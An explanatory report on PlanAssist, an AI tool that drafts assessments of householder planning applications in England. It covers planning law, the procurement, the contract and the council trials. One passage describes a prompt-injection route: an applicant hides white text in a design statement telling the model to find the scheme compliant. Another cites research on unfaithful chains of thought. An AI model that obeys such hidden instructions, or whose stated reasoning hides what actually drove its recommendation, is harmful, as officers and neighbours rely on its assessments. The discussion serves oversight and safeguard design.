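# PlanAssist, the AI tool for planning checks built by Google DeepMind and the UK government

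## How a home-extension application is decided in England

PlanAssist is an AI tool that checks applications to extend or alter a home in England and drafts an assessment for the council's planning officer, who makes the decision. Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and the British AI firm Faculty built it for the UK government. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026), a post on Google DeepMind's website, says PlanAssist reduces assessment times for these applications by up to 58%.

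Building work that changes the outside of a house generally needs planning permission. The local planning authority, usually the council, grants or refuses permission, and one of its employees, a planning officer, assesses the application. A request to alter or extend a single house is called a householder application. Typical examples are a rear extension, a loft conversion with a dormer window or a new garage. The category excludes work on flats and any scheme that changes the number of homes in a building.

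Planning is devolved, so Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own laws and systems. PlanAssist is for England only, and the rules described below are English.

### Works that need no application

Ministers have granted permission in advance for many minor works, known as permitted development, so a homeowner whose plans fit the limits can build without applying. The limits are in the General Permitted Development Order 2015, and many are simple measurements. Among other conditions, a single-storey rear extension must be no more than four metres high and must extend no more than three metres beyond the original rear wall of a terraced or semi-detached house, or four metres for a detached one.

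An extension deeper than those limits can go through a lighter procedure called prior approval if it is no more than six metres deep, or eight for a detached house. The homeowner notifies the council, which writes to the adjoining neighbours and considers the effect on them only if one of them objects. Conservation areas have tighter limits, and a council can withdraw some of these rights in a chosen area by making an Article 4 direction.

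The simplest extensions never reach an officer as householder applications. Other extensions usually do because they exceed a fixed limit or because the house is in an area with stricter limits. Most of these applications are routine, but few can be decided by measurement alone.

### One rear extension, from submission to appeal

The owners of a semi-detached house who want a two-storey rear extension four metres deep must apply for planning permission, because permitted development allows a depth of only three metres for two storeys.

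The owners send the council a form, a location plan, scaled drawings, a certificate of who owns the land, and a fee. The council first checks that the package is complete, which is called validation. Most of this is rule-checking, such as confirming that a drawing has a scale. The council uses some discretion when it asks for extras, such as a tree survey, because it has to decide whether the site warrants one. A new national policy, DM2, is meant to standardise those requests. Planning Portal, which runs the website where applicants submit their forms, welcomes the policy in *Government publishes latest NPPF with new strategic sites policy* (2026) as a precedent for consistent information requirements with a level of detail that suits each case. If something is missing, the owners must supply it before the official period for deciding the application starts.

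The council must then publicise the application by either putting up a notice on or near the site or writing to the adjoining owners or occupiers. It may also consult specialists, such as a conservation officer or the highway authority. The planning officer reads the responses and separates the points that are relevant in planning law, such as lost light, lost privacy or parking, from those that are not, such as a fall in the value of the house next door. An experienced officer can do this almost mechanically, but deciding how much weight to give a valid objection is harder. In *How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system*, written for Faculty, Maltby and Leow (2026) say that AI tools now generate complaints too, and that complaints arrive in higher volumes than ever before.

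No statute requires the officer to visit the site, but officers usually do, partly because applicants' drawings tend to show their own house much better than the neighbour's. On site, the officer can see whether the ground slopes and whether the neighbour's nearest window lights a kitchen or a landing.

The officer also checks for constraints, which are designations that restrict what an owner may build, such as a conservation area, a protected tree, a flood zone or the Green Belt. Looking these up is rule-checking, provided the map is right. Many councils still hold the records as old paper documents, and the government built a separate AI tool, Extract, to digitise them. Working out what a constraint implies can take judgement. In a conservation area, for example, the Planning (Listed Buildings and Conservation Areas) Act 1990 requires the council to pay special attention to preserving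 or enhancing the area's character or appearance, and no measurement can settle whether a particular extension does that.

The officer then checks the proposal against planning policy. Under section 38(6) of the Planning and Compulsory Purchase Act 2004, the council must follow its development plan unless other relevant considerations justify a different decision. The development plan consists mainly of the council's local plan and any neighbourhood plan. The main national policy document is the UK government's *National Planning Policy Framework*, which covers design, heritage, flooding and the Green Belt, among other topics. Ministers published a heavily restructured version on 17 August 2026, which separates the policies for writing plans from those for deciding applications. The latter took effect the same day, according to the *Planning update newsletter 18 August 2026* (2026).

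One of the new policies favours the owners. According to Planning Portal, officers should approve proposals within towns, villages and other built-up areas unless the adverse effects substantially outweigh the benefits. The policy excludes the Green Belt and lists other kinds of protected land where the harm is likely to justify refusal. Planning Portal also notes that the policy's effect will depend on how councils and inspectors interpret "substantially".

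Planning officers use both measurement and judgement to assess how an extension would affect a neighbour's light. Many councils publish design guidance with a 45-degree test. On the floor plan, the officer draws a line at 45 degrees from the centre of the neighbour's nearest window towards the proposed extension, which fails the test if it crosses the line. If the two houses share a rear building line and the extension's side wall is *d* metres to one side of the window's centre, the extension fails when it is more than *d* metres deep. For example, if *d* is 2.5 metres, a four-metre extension fails by 1.5 metres.

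Anyone with the drawings, or any software that reads them reliably, should get the same result from the test. But an application that fails can still be approved. The room may have a second window, an old outbuilding may already block the light, or the affected window may face south and stay bright for most of the day. The officer has to judge whether the remaining harm is bad enough to justify refusing permission, and competent officers can disagree.

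In *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), which funds PlanAssist, divides the work between AI and the planning officer. AI does the administrative work of sorting applications, finding relevant policies and precedents, and flagging constraints. The officer weighs competing considerations, applies knowledge of the local context and considers the effect on people's homes. This division is reasonable but not clear-cut, because the choice of relevant policies already shapes the outcome. An officer is unlikely to weigh a policy that nobody put in front of them. Maltby and Leow also describe PlanAssist as recommending whether to accept the application, accept it with conditions or decline it, which goes beyond administration.

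The officer can approve the application, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. The officer's report covers the site, the policies, the objections and the reasoning, and ends with a recommendation. Conditions on a rear extension might require matching brick, or obscured glass in a side window. If the council refuses the application, it must give its reasons.

The owners then have 12 weeks to appeal to the Planning Inspectorate, the national body that reconsiders refused applications. For householder cases, an inspector normally works from the written papers and a site visit. Neighbours cannot appeal against an approval, as Putney.news' *Any say on your neighbour's proposed extension is quietly being axed* (2026) points out. They can ask the High Court for judicial review, but a judge will consider only whether the council acted lawfully, not whether the extension blocks too much light.

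### Who takes the decision

Elected councillors are responsible for their council's planning decisions, but they vote on very few of them. The Local Government Act 1972 lets a council give an officer the power to decide, and the result is called a delegated decision. *The National Scheme of Delegation*, by the law firm Foot Anstey, puts the delegated share at 96% of all applications in England, stable since 2014. The rest go to a planning committee, a group of councillors who discuss the officer's report in public and vote.

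Until autumn 2026, each council set its own rules for which applications went to committee. Many let a councillor or parish council "call in" an application that officers would otherwise have decided, so a contested home extension could go to a committee vote.

The National Scheme of Delegation has replaced those local rules. The government laid draft regulations before Parliament in June 2026, both Houses approved them, and a minister signed the final version on 15 July. They took effect on 31 October 2026, the same day Google DeepMind published its PlanAssist post. Four days later, Bailie (2026) reported in *Changes to planning and highway committees* that the changes were operating in County Durham.

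The UK government's *Town and Country Planning (Discharge of Local Planning Authority Functions) (England) Regulations* (2026) require an officer to decide every ordinary householder application and prohibit the council from limiting the officer's discretion over the decision. The same rules apply to developments of up to nine homes on less than half a hectare and to minor commercial applications. A larger development can go to a committee of at most 13 members, but only if a nominated councillor and a nominated officer both agree that it raises issues of real significance for the area or for planning policy. Councils must also have regard to the statutory guidance on these rules, the UK government's *Planning Committees and the National Scheme of Delegation of Planning Functions* (2026).

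A few home extensions can still reach a committee:

- The applicant is a councillor or an officer of the same council, or the council has some other interest in the case.
- The house is a listed building and the extension is connected with an application for listed building consent.
- The owners have already built the extension and are asking for permission afterwards.

In each case the nominated councillor and officer must agree to refer it. If they do not, an officer decides.

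The government argues that the scheme gives applicants more certainty and lets councillors concentrate on the most significant developments, according to Designing Buildings' *National Scheme of Delegation* (2026). In *Planning changes coming into force from 31 October*, Maidstone Borough Council tells residents that they can still comment and that relevant points will still count, but that councillors and parish councils lose their call-in powers. The regulations require ministers to publish a review by 31 October 2028. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, wants that review a year sooner because it fears the rules could weaken local democracy (Eichler, 2026, *LGA urges earlier review of planning rules over democratic concerns*).

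The scheme moves few applications from committees to officers, because 96% of decisions are already delegated. Those it does move are probably the contested ones, where neighbours had persuaded a councillor to intervene. A committee would previously have questioned the officer's report on these in public. Now nobody outside the planning department has to examine the reasoning before the council issues its decision, so it matters more how carefully an officer reads an AI-written draft.

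### The statutory clock and the officer's hours

The Development Management Procedure Order 2015 gives a council eight weeks to decide a householder application and 13 weeks for a major scheme. The period starts the day after the council receives a valid application, so time spent correcting an incomplete one does not count.

The applicant and the council can agree in writing to a later date. Often the officer has found a problem that new drawings could fix, and the applicant would rather wait three weeks than be refused. If the deadline passes with no agreement, the applicant can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate as though the council had refused, but must then wait for the Inspectorate's decision. The UK government's *Planning applications in England* (2025) counts decisions as on time if they are made within the statutory weeks "or the agreed time", so a council can have an excellent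 record while many of its applicants wait longer than eight weeks.

The same 2015 order also sets a minimum time for a decision. Neighbours have 21 days to comment, whether they learn of the application from a site notice or by letter, and the council cannot decide before that period ends. In its June 2026 press release, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, the UK government says it aims to cut the average householder case from eight weeks to four. An officer can look up constraints, visit the site and start a draft while the comments come in, but under a four-week target would then have at most a week to deal with the last objections and finish. That looks tight but feasible for a simple case. MHCLG also mentions a long-term goal of "near instant processing for routine decisions". Under the present publicity rules, that could apply only to the officer's work, and a homeowner would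 still wait three weeks for permission.

Assessment time, the hours an officer spends working on an application, is a small part of decision time, the weeks between a valid application and the decision. For most of those weeks the officer isn't working on the application, perhaps because the comment period is still open, a consultee hasn't replied, the applicant's architect is redrawing something, or the officer hasn't got to it yet.

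Faster work by officers automatically shortens only the last of these waits, the time an application spends in an officer's queue. If an officer has 30 hours a week for casework and a queue of 40 applications that each need six hours, a new application waits eight weeks for its turn (the numbers are invented for illustration). If a tool cuts the work to three hours per application, the wait falls to four weeks. But if an officer has no queue, and cases take eight weeks because a consultee replies in week seven, saving the same three hours doesn't get the homeowner a decision any sooner.

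Public statements about PlanAssist have used both decision time and assessment time. In June 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) said it aimed to help officers cut "decision times" by 50%, in line with the government's promise of four weeks instead of eight. In October, Larter and Thacker announced a 58% cut in "assessment times". A council could reduce its officers' hours by that much and still take eight weeks to issue its decisions.

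## How PlanAssist was commissioned and who is testing it

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) opened the competition to build PlanAssist on 27 October 2025, on behalf of MHCLG. The project was then called Augmented Planning Decisions (APD) and kept that name for a year. DSIT wanted to cut processing from more than eight weeks to about four. The tender notice, in the procurement record from the Cabinet Office (2026), excludes from that target everything software can't be expected to speed up: the 21-day consultation, site visits, neighbour notifications, replies from outside consultees and committee dates. The UK government's June 2026 press release repeated the target without these exclusions, so a homeowner could easily take it as a forecast of their own wait.

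The notice also required bidders to show that they understood policy research, report writing and "planning balance evaluation", the weighing of a scheme's benefits against its harms. The tool was to assist officers with all of this and give "reasoned, verifiable recommendations". MHCLG later described a narrower tool than the one DSIT put out to tender, with the weighing left to the officer.

PlanAssist was to cover householder applications first, and later other types from the category that planning statistics call "other" applications. That category also includes changes of use, advertisements, listed building consents and some demolition, and it makes up 69% of applications in England. The press release attributes nearly that share to householder applications alone, as does *Building better planning*, a project page by the Incubator for AI (i.AI), the technical team inside DSIT that works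 with MHCLG on the tool. Both overstate how much of the national caseload PlanAssist is currently built for.

PlanAssist's possible users include England's 317 local planning authorities, the devolved administrations and the Planning Inspectorate. The Inspectorate hears appeals, so it could end up using the same tool as the officers whose decisions it reviews.

### A competition judged on working prototypes

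DSIT used the competitive flexible procedure, created by the Procurement Act 2023 and available to public bodies since 2025. It lets the buyer design its own sequence of stages and publish them in advance. According to i.AI, this shortened the process and let the government assess live demonstrations as well as paperwork. The technology trade body techUK (2025) called the tender a pioneering use of the procedure.

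The first stage was a questionnaire, with 40% of the marks for frontier AI and technical capability, 25% for software development and integration, 20% for the team and 15% for social value. Thirty-five suppliers applied and DSIT shortlisted five, according to *Augmented Planning Decisions (APD) Solution Procurement* (Hall, 2025), the invitation sent to the finalists on 16 December.

Each finalist then had to build a prototype, unpaid, in a development period that ran from 18 December to 12 January. DSIT supplied 60 sample planning cases with verified answers to test it on. The bidders had to report:

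- how many cases the prototype failed to finish
- how many it decided correctly
- how many it decided correctly for the right reasons
- how many false positives it produced

DSIT scheduled the demonstrations for 13 and 14 January in Whitehall, with two hours for each bidder. At the end of each, officials were to produce three cases that the bidder had never seen, for the prototype to work through live. The demonstration counted for 40% of the final score, the written answers for 40% and the price for 20%. Assessors were to seal their demonstration scores until they had marked the written answers. MHCLG says planners helped assess the prototypes.

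Testing prototypes on planning cases is a much better way to buy software than reading descriptions of it. Asking about the reasoning as well as the outcome was sensible, since a tool can approve the right extension for a bad reason. But the test was a weak measure of accuracy, because bidders had the 60 cases for weeks and could tune their prototypes to them, and only three cases were unseen. A prototype that decides 70% of cases correctly would get all three right about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). Verified answers are also less reliable for borderline extensions, where the "correct" decision may just be the one a particular officer reached.

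### The award, the price and the partners

DSIT announced on 5 February 2026 that Google Cloud EMEA Limited had won the contract, ahead of AtkinsRéalis, Cognizant, Endava and PA Consulting. None of the five was a small or medium-sized firm.

The contract price is quoted as either £6.9 million or £8.2 million, depending on whether VAT is included. DSIT's award notice, *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions* (2026), lists £6,906,513 without VAT and £8,287,815.60 with it. Before the competition, DSIT had estimated £10 million including VAT.

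The winning bid came from three companies. Google Cloud holds the contract, and the notice lists DeepMind Technologies and Faculty Science as its associated organisations, a term the tender documents use for consortium members or subcontractors. MHCLG credits Google DeepMind and Faculty with developing the prototype, and the government calls Faculty the "delivery partner". The consultancy Accenture now owns Faculty, whose chief executive is also Accenture's chief technology officer. The tool runs on Gemini, Google's family of AI models.

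On the government side, MHCLG pays for the tool, decided the award, and will own and operate it. DSIT's Commercial Innovation Hub ran the competition as MHCLG's agent. i.AI works on development with MHCLG's Digital Planning Programme, and the requirements are based on i.AI's engineers' experience with Extract. The councils test the tool on behalf of other councils and tell the developers what officers need from it.

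In December 2025, while the competition was still open, the government and Google DeepMind signed a memorandum of understanding on wider cooperation in AI. Google DeepMind lists the planning tool under its "National Partnerships for AI", presenting it as part of a broader relationship with government. The procurement had begun several weeks before the memorandum, so the memorandum can't have started it, and Google still had to beat four other finalists.

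The timing is still awkward, because one of the companies behind a bid was agreeing a partnership with the buyer's government while the buyer was choosing a supplier. The tender pack contained rules on conflicts of interest, but the government has not published its conflict assessment, and the award notice contains no scores. The documents are also inconsistent about earlier contact with the industry. The tender notice mentions "high level market engagement" to check feasibility, which it says gave no supplier an unfair advantage, but Hall's invitation states that no preliminary market engagement took place. None of this is evidence that the result was wrong, but outsiders have little information to check it against.

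### What the contract allows

The competition was meant to be quick, and the first timetable had the contract starting on 16 January 2026. But the parties signed on 21 April, and the contract began on 5 May. It runs until 4 August 2028, and the government can extend it by a year.

DSIT planned a three-month alpha phase for early tests of a prototype, then a year of beta testing and scaling up in real use, then a year of support and further growth. MHCLG decides whether each new phase goes ahead, and the draft terms let it end the contract after any phase on 30 days' notice. Hall lists possible grounds for ending it: the benefits don't justify the cost, councils are unwilling to continue, the tool isn't ready, ministers no longer back the policy, or the money isn't approved. Bidders had to accept the draft terms without negotiation, so the signed contract probably follows them closely.

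The government owns what the suppliers create specifically for planning: the workflows, the methods for interpreting policy, the screens officers use, the code that connects to councils' systems and any training data derived from planning decisions. MHCLG wanted ownership so that it could give the tool to every council through Open Digital Planning, a group of more than 200 authorities that share software. It may also publish this material under an open licence, according to DSIT's *Procurement Specific Questionnaire for AI-Augmented Planning Decisions Tender* (2025).

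Google keeps ownership of its underlying models and any changes to them. The government also owns "planning-specific fine-tuning", which means further training of a model on specialist examples. Fine-tuning normally changes the model, so the division of ownership is not entirely clear here. Either way, a version of Gemini tuned for planning would be of little use to a council without access to Gemini.

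Planning files contain names, addresses and neighbours' comments, so the data terms matter to more people than just the applicants. DSIT allowed only public or anonymised data in the demonstrations. It proposed a £20 million cap on liability for data protection failures under the contract, compared with a general annual cap of £5 million or 150% of the year's charges, whichever is greater. The supplier must carry £5 million of cyber insurance, and MHCLG leads the security checks.

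These terms also determine how dependent the government becomes on one supplier. The government can leave at the end of each phase and owns the planning-specific code, and the supplier had to draft an exit plan within a month of the start. A successor could take over much of the system, though it would probably have to replace the model and test every check again. Other terms favour Google. The government removed the standard limit on the supplier's profit margin, and it can't benchmark the service against the market until the beta phase ends. By then many more councils may have connected the tool to their systems, which would make switching harder. Extract also uses Google's technology, according to Google's *Scaling the UK government's AI vision*, so the government's two main AI tools for planning depend on the same company.

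The procurement record lists three performance measures for the signed contract: response times, incident resolution times and completion of root cause analysis, which means finding out why something broke. These look like measures of an IT service. None of them measures whether PlanAssist recommends the right decision or saves officers time, so evidence on those questions has to come from the trials.

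### From three councils to fifteen

The alpha trials began in early May 2026 in Barnet and Camden, both London boroughs, and in Dorset, a largely rural county. DSIT had planned to use only one or two councils. All three councils volunteered, and MHCLG says it chose them for their different planning environments and computer systems, to see whether the prototype was robust across them. Councils that volunteer for an AI trial may be keener on the technology than most. The councils also shape the product. Ross Houston, the Barnet councillor responsible for homes and regeneration, said taking part early had given the council "a direct influence" on its design.

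Ministers presented the tool to the public on 17 June, together with the national release of Extract. In statements that month, the UK government and i.AI both expected up to ten more councils to join later in 2026 if the results were good, while MHCLG said nine more, for 12 months, with a decision at the end of the summer. Nine would have brought the total to twelve, the number Hall's invitation had set for the first group of councils before a rollout to the other 305.

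The national timetable was even less definite. The press release refers to the technology being "rolled out nationwide by 2027" in one passage and to a national rollout "planned from 2027" in its notes to editors. MHCLG was more cautious, saying that a wider rollout in 2027 was possible but would depend on the evidence. The invitation to tender allowed a full year for the national rollout after the beta, finishing in April 2028, but assumed that the contract would start in late January. It started 14 weeks later, and a delay of the same length would push the finish to the summer of 2028, about when the contract's initial term ends. The rollout could still start in 2027, but to complete it that year the suppliers would need to move much faster than the tender asked.

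Larter and Thacker announced the next step in a post on 31 October, by which time the tool had its new name, PlanAssist. The government is adding twelve councils to the original three, according to GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026). The total of fifteen is more than either of the June figures. Under the tender terms, only the government could decide to go beyond the alpha, although Blake (2026), in *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots*, describes the expansion as DeepMind's.

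MHCLG had said in June that it would extend the tests only if the prototype showed "clear benefits and value in practice". Going ahead with more councils than planned suggests that officials were satisfied with what they saw over the summer. The larger group should also be a harder test, because the new councils will bring local plans, map data and case-management software that the developers did not have when they built the prototype. DSIT also required the beta to support at least 2,000 planning officers at once, compared with at least 100 for the alpha.

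## What PlanAssist does with an application, step by step

The makers of PlanAssist described most of its functions in June 2026, when it was still a prototype that MHCLG expected to "change significantly". The tender documents are much more detailed, but they show what the government ordered, which may not be what the suppliers built.

*Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) lists four jobs for the prototype: gathering the data on a case, finding the relevant policies, summarising feedback and drafting the assessment. The summary line of Larter and Thacker's October post mentions only "routine planning checks". Blake's press account gives a longer list for the October version, but it is second-hand. The June column below combines Larter and Thacker's list with the accounts by Maltby and Leow and by MHCLG.

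| Function | Makers and ministry, June | Press account, October version |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the application | Key data from the application | Text, drawings and photographs |
| Finding missing items | Data gaps, validation of details | Completeness of the documents |
| Checking constraints | Flags constraints, compares with local maps | Listed buildings and tree preservation orders |
| Checking policy | National and local policies, with exact citations | National and local policies |
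| Summarising comments | Neighbours and consultees | Public comments |
| Finding past decisions | Precedents | Earlier decisions and objections on the property |
| Drafting | Report with reasons and proposed conditions | Initial assessment |
| Recommending | Approve, approve with conditions or refuse | A draft recommendation |

Drawings, photographs and the property's history appear only in the October column. The suppliers may have added them over the summer, or may have left them out of the shorter June descriptions.

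### A team of AI agents

Maltby and Leow write that PlanAssist gives each officer "a team of AI agents" working in the background. An agent here is a language model with a task, written instructions and access to tools such as a map search or a store of policy documents. It can look something up, use the result to choose its next search, and repeat this many times before answering, whereas an ordinary chatbot mostly answers from what the user has typed.

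Faculty gives three examples of what the agents do: validate the applicant's details against local maps, summarise comments, and check the proposal against policy. Splitting up the work lets engineers test each job separately and lets an officer see which one went wrong. It also allows the slow work to be done early. DSIT wanted the tool to process 95% of applications in under five seconds, which seems unrealistic for a model reading a full set of drawings. The target is more plausible if the agents have finished before the officer opens the case, and Larter and Thacker do mention "pre-processing backlogs".

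Faculty doesn't say how many agents are in the "team" or whether they check each other's work. As far as its makers have described it, the tool runs on Gemini throughout, so the agents are less independent than several officers with separate opinions would be. If Gemini tends to misread a certain kind of drawing, a second agent will probably misread it too.

Errors can also accumulate across steps. Suppose PlanAssist has eight steps and gets each one right 97% of the time (an invented figure). If the errors are independent, it gets all eight right in only 78% of cases (0.97⁸ = 0.78). The officer is supposed to catch the errors in the other 22%, so the accuracy of the final result depends heavily on how easy each kind of error is to see.

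### Reading the drawings and finding the gaps

The following case is invented to illustrate the functions above, and its results are not real output from PlanAssist. The owners of a semi-detached house in a conservation area want a single-storey rear extension, four metres deep and three metres high, with a flat roof and grey render. The lighter prior approval procedure for deeper extensions doesn't apply in conservation areas, so they make a householder application. Two neighbours object.

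PlanAssist extracts the proposal's depth, height, materials and distance to the boundary from the owners' form, plans, elevations and photographs. Larter and Thacker describe a single screen where planners can review this information.

Scale is an obvious source of error. The owners' architect drew the plan at 1:100 for A3 paper, so the extension's four-metre depth is 40 millimetres on the page. If the owners upload a copy reduced to A4, the same line is about 28 millimetres long, and software that measures it and applies the printed scale will record a depth of 2.8 metres. The extension would then seem to be within the three-metre limit for permitted development. A scale bar would expose the mistake because it shrinks with the drawing, and so would a written dimension. Without either, the officer has little reason to doubt the 2.8-metre figure.

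The tool then compares the package with the council's list of required documents and reports what is missing. In the invented case, the council requires a heritage statement in conservation areas, and the owners have not sent one. The tool can check for the document mechanically, but the officer should judge whether two paragraphs in the architect's covering letter will do instead.

If the tool reports that the statement is missing when it is in another file, the council may write to the owners unnecessarily and delay the start of the eight weeks. If the tool overlooks a missing document, the eight weeks start and the officer discovers the problem halfway through. Blake writes that the check means fewer requests for missing information, but the check alone wouldn't necessarily reduce them, because someone still has to ask the owners for a document they forgot. The council could, however,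 ask sooner and for everything at once.

### Constraints and policies

To find constraints, PlanAssist looks up the site's location on the council's maps. DSIT required the tool to handle records of conservation areas, listed buildings, tree preservation orders and Article 4 directions. The lookup is mechanical, but councils make some of the maps with Extract, which is itself an AI tool. A boundary misplaced by ten metres could put the owners' back garden outside the conservation area, and every later step would then treat the case as an ordinary extension.

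The search can also be accurate but too narrow. No tree preservation order covers the owners' garden, so the tool reports none. But most trees in a conservation area have some protection, because the owner must give the council six weeks' notice before cutting them down. A check that looks only for individual orders would miss this.

Next, the tool selects the policies that apply. A common way to do this is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents and passes the most relevant passages to the model. DSIT listed it as one of several acceptable techniques, but it isn't clear from the June accounts whether PlanAssist uses it. With this technique, someone has to keep the store up to date. The invented application arrives in September 2026, a few weeks after the national policies for deciding applications changed. If the store still holds the old *National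 Planning Policy Framework*, the tool can accurately cite and quote a paragraph that is out of date. MHCLG says it is working with experts, including the Planning Inspectorate, on how the tool handles policy, precedent and constraints.

The tool then checks the proposal against each policy. According to Maltby and Leow, the officer gets a step-by-step analysis of whether the application complies and can click on each part to see the information behind it. Larter and Thacker promise "exact citations for the officer to verify".

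Some of these tests are arithmetic. The centre of the adjoining neighbour's kitchen window is 3.2 metres from the line of the extension's side wall, so the four-metre extension fails the 45-degree test by 0.8 metres. With the misread depth of 2.8 metres, it would have passed, and nothing in the written analysis would have looked odd.

The officer still has to interpret the result. The owners could probably build a three-metre extension in matching brick without applying, so the officer should ask how much worse the fourth metre makes things for the neighbour. Planners call what the owners could build without applying the fallback position, and it can greatly change how much a failed test matters. The officer also has to judge the effect on the conservation area. One officer might think a low extension that nobody can see from the street does no harm, while another might object to grey render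 on a row of brick houses.

An officer can open a citation to confirm that the passage exists and matches what the tool reports. For example, if the council's design guide states that extensions should "not normally" exceed three metres and the draft turns this into a firm limit, the officer can easily catch the error by reading the passage. Citations don't help the officer spot a relevant policy that the tool never retrieved, because the draft has no citation for it.

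### Comments and site history

Larter and Thacker say that the tool reviews individual consultation letters to identify the key objections. In the invented case, the adjoining neighbour complains about light to the kitchen and adds that the ground slopes, so the new wall would stand half a metre higher on their side. The second neighbour writes a page about house prices, which are irrelevant in planning law, and near the end mentions a mature pear tree on the boundary that the drawings don't show.

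A summary that reads "concerned about effect on property value" would accurately cover nine-tenths of the second letter but omit the only part that matters. The officer can avoid this by reading both letters, which takes a few minutes. With two hundred letters, a summary would save far more time, but the officer would be much less likely to check it against the originals. Timing could also be a problem, because the tool has to redo any summary it wrote in the first week once the last letters arrive.

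Applicants and neighbours write much of what the tool reads, and some have a strong interest in the result. This creates a risk of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document. An applicant could add a line in white lettering to a design statement, invisible to the officer, telling the model to find the scheme compliant. DSIT required protection against attacks on the system, and Google includes prompt injection among the risks its cloud platform helps the government mitigate, but neither gives any test results.

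The tool also searches past decisions. DSIT wanted it to find relevant precedents and use them in its recommendation. In the invented case, the council approved a 3.5-metre extension two doors away in 2019 and refused a five-metre one at the owners' own house in 2016. These decisions are easy to find if the records are digital, but deciding which is the better guide is much harder, because the policies have changed since and the neighbour's window may be in a different place. Blake says the interpretation of precedent stays with the officer, but a tool that uses precedents in its recommendation has already interpreted them in some way.

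### The draft report and the recommendation

The tool uses all this to draft the officer's report, including the reasons and any proposed conditions, and then recommends an outcome. GadgetBond published an image of a householder application form with a green stamp, "PlanAssist Recommended Approval - for planner review". The image may be a promotional graphic rather than the officer's real screen, but it fits Maltby and Leow's account of the tool's recommendations.

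For the invented extension, a plausible draft would recommend approval on condition that the owners use matching brick instead of render. To recommend this, the tool has to give the failed daylight test less weight than the general national policy in favour of development in built-up areas, and treat brick as enough to protect the conservation area. These are the competing considerations that MHCLG says the officer balances. The officer can reject the draft, but starts from a recommendation they did not make.

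After visiting the site and finding the pear tree and the slope, a good officer might ask the owners for new drawings before deciding, with the depth cut to 3.2 metres, just enough to pass the 45-degree test, and the foundations moved away from the roots. Such negotiation is a normal part of the job and often produces a better extension than simply approving or refusing the application. Nothing in the makers' descriptions suggests that PlanAssist proposes changes like these, though an officer using it still could.

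The officer can change everything in the draft. Larter and Thacker write that officers "review every line the tool generates", which describes how they are supposed to work and can't guarantee that they do. DSIT asked for firmer safeguards:

- The system must not issue a decision without an officer's explicit approval signature.
- Officers must be able to choose a different conclusion and record their reasons.
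- The tool must pass cases with low confidence or conflicting policies to a person for attention.
- The supplier must track how often officers override the tool and use the overrides to improve it.

An override rate of 3% could mean that the tool is very accurate, or that officers are accepting recommendations they should overrule, a tendency known as automation bias. Confidence scores also need to be checked against real decisions, because a score of 90% is useful only if the tool is right in about nine out of ten such cases.

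### Error rates

The June accounts from Google DeepMind, Google Cloud, Faculty and MHCLG don't give the version of Gemini or an error rate for any step. Google called the results at that stage "early and experimental". Without error rates, a council can't tell whether to worry most about the drawings, the policies or the letters.

DSIT requires the supplier to measure accuracy and report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the tool's flags that are correct) and recall (the share of real problems that it flags). The formula is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Suppose a batch of applications contains 20 real policy conflicts and the tool raises 25 flags, 15 of them correct. Precision is 15/25 = 0.60, recall is 15/20 = 0.75, and F1 is 0.67.

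F1 is a reasonable summary but not ideal for this job, because it treats precision and recall alike. In the example there are ten false alarms and five missed conflicts. An officer sees each false alarm and can dismiss it, though this takes some time. Nothing alerts the officer to a missed conflict, and a neighbour may have to live with the result. DSIT also told bidders to minimise false positives, and a supplier who tries too hard to do so will tend to miss more real problems. Separate figures for missed conflicts and false alarms at each step would be more useful to councils than a single score.

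### The audit trail

Larter and Thacker say the prototype "records its work at every step", giving "a clear chain of thought and a robust audit trail for every decision". DSIT had specified a log that nobody can alter, covering the application's arrival, every assessment step, the officer's review and the final decision, with times and the software and model versions. It also wanted the system to switch automatically to another model provider if the first one failed. Recording the model matters because, after a switch, two models could have handled similar extensions for the same council on the same day.

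A log like this could settle many factual questions. For the invented extension, it could show that the tool retrieved the August 2026 national policies, recorded a depth of four metres, and produced its last summary of comments before the second letter arrived. It could also show that the officer deleted a paragraph or opened a citation, but not that the officer read the passage carefully.

The "chain of thought", the reasoning that a language model writes out on the way to its answer, needs more caution. The answer comes from a huge calculation inside the model, and the written reasoning can leave out something that changed the answer.

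Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are old and neither is Gemini, so the percentages don't transfer to PlanAssist, but its written reasoning probably also sometimes leaves out what influenced its answer.

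In a planning case, a model might lean towards approval because the drawings look professional, or because most of the past cases it retrieved were approvals, and then write a sensible paragraph about matching brick. The officer could check every sentence in it and find nothing wrong. Human reports have the same weakness, since officers don't always know what swayed them. If the stated reasons are correct and sufficient, the decision may still be good. The greater risk is that someone looking for systematic errors may never find the real cause if they read only the written reasoning.

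Testers can look for such causes more directly by changing one detail and rerunning the case. For example, they could replace the architect's drawings with rougher ones showing the same dimensions, or swap the order of the two objections. If the recommendation changes, something other than planning policy is affecting it. DSIT required simulation environments for safe testing, so the supplier should be able to run these experiments before an officer relies on the tool.

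### The application data standard

Many of the errors above start when software has to interpret a document written for people. MHCLG Digital's *Data-driven development management* (2026) says that applicants enter information in different formats, some details are missing or hard to find, and each council stores the results differently. On 18 November 2026 the ministry opened a consultation on England's first mandatory data standard for planning applications. It closes on 30 December.

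The proposed regulations would require applicants to submit all planning applications as structured, machine-readable data. A data standard sets which facts a form must contain and how software records each one, so every council's system would list "grey render" under wall materials instead of leaving it somewhere in a PDF. The standard would apply when the owners submit the application and when the council decides it. Online application services would have to supply data in this form, and councils would have to process and publish it to the same specification. The ministry has funded five pilots with the main suppliers of councils' planning software.

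A website could reject an incomplete form before the owners send it, which would do part of PlanAssist's second step at a better time. Developers could also connect the tool to new councils more easily, because DSIT wants it to work with several case-management systems. A national set of published decisions would give the tool better material for finding precedents.

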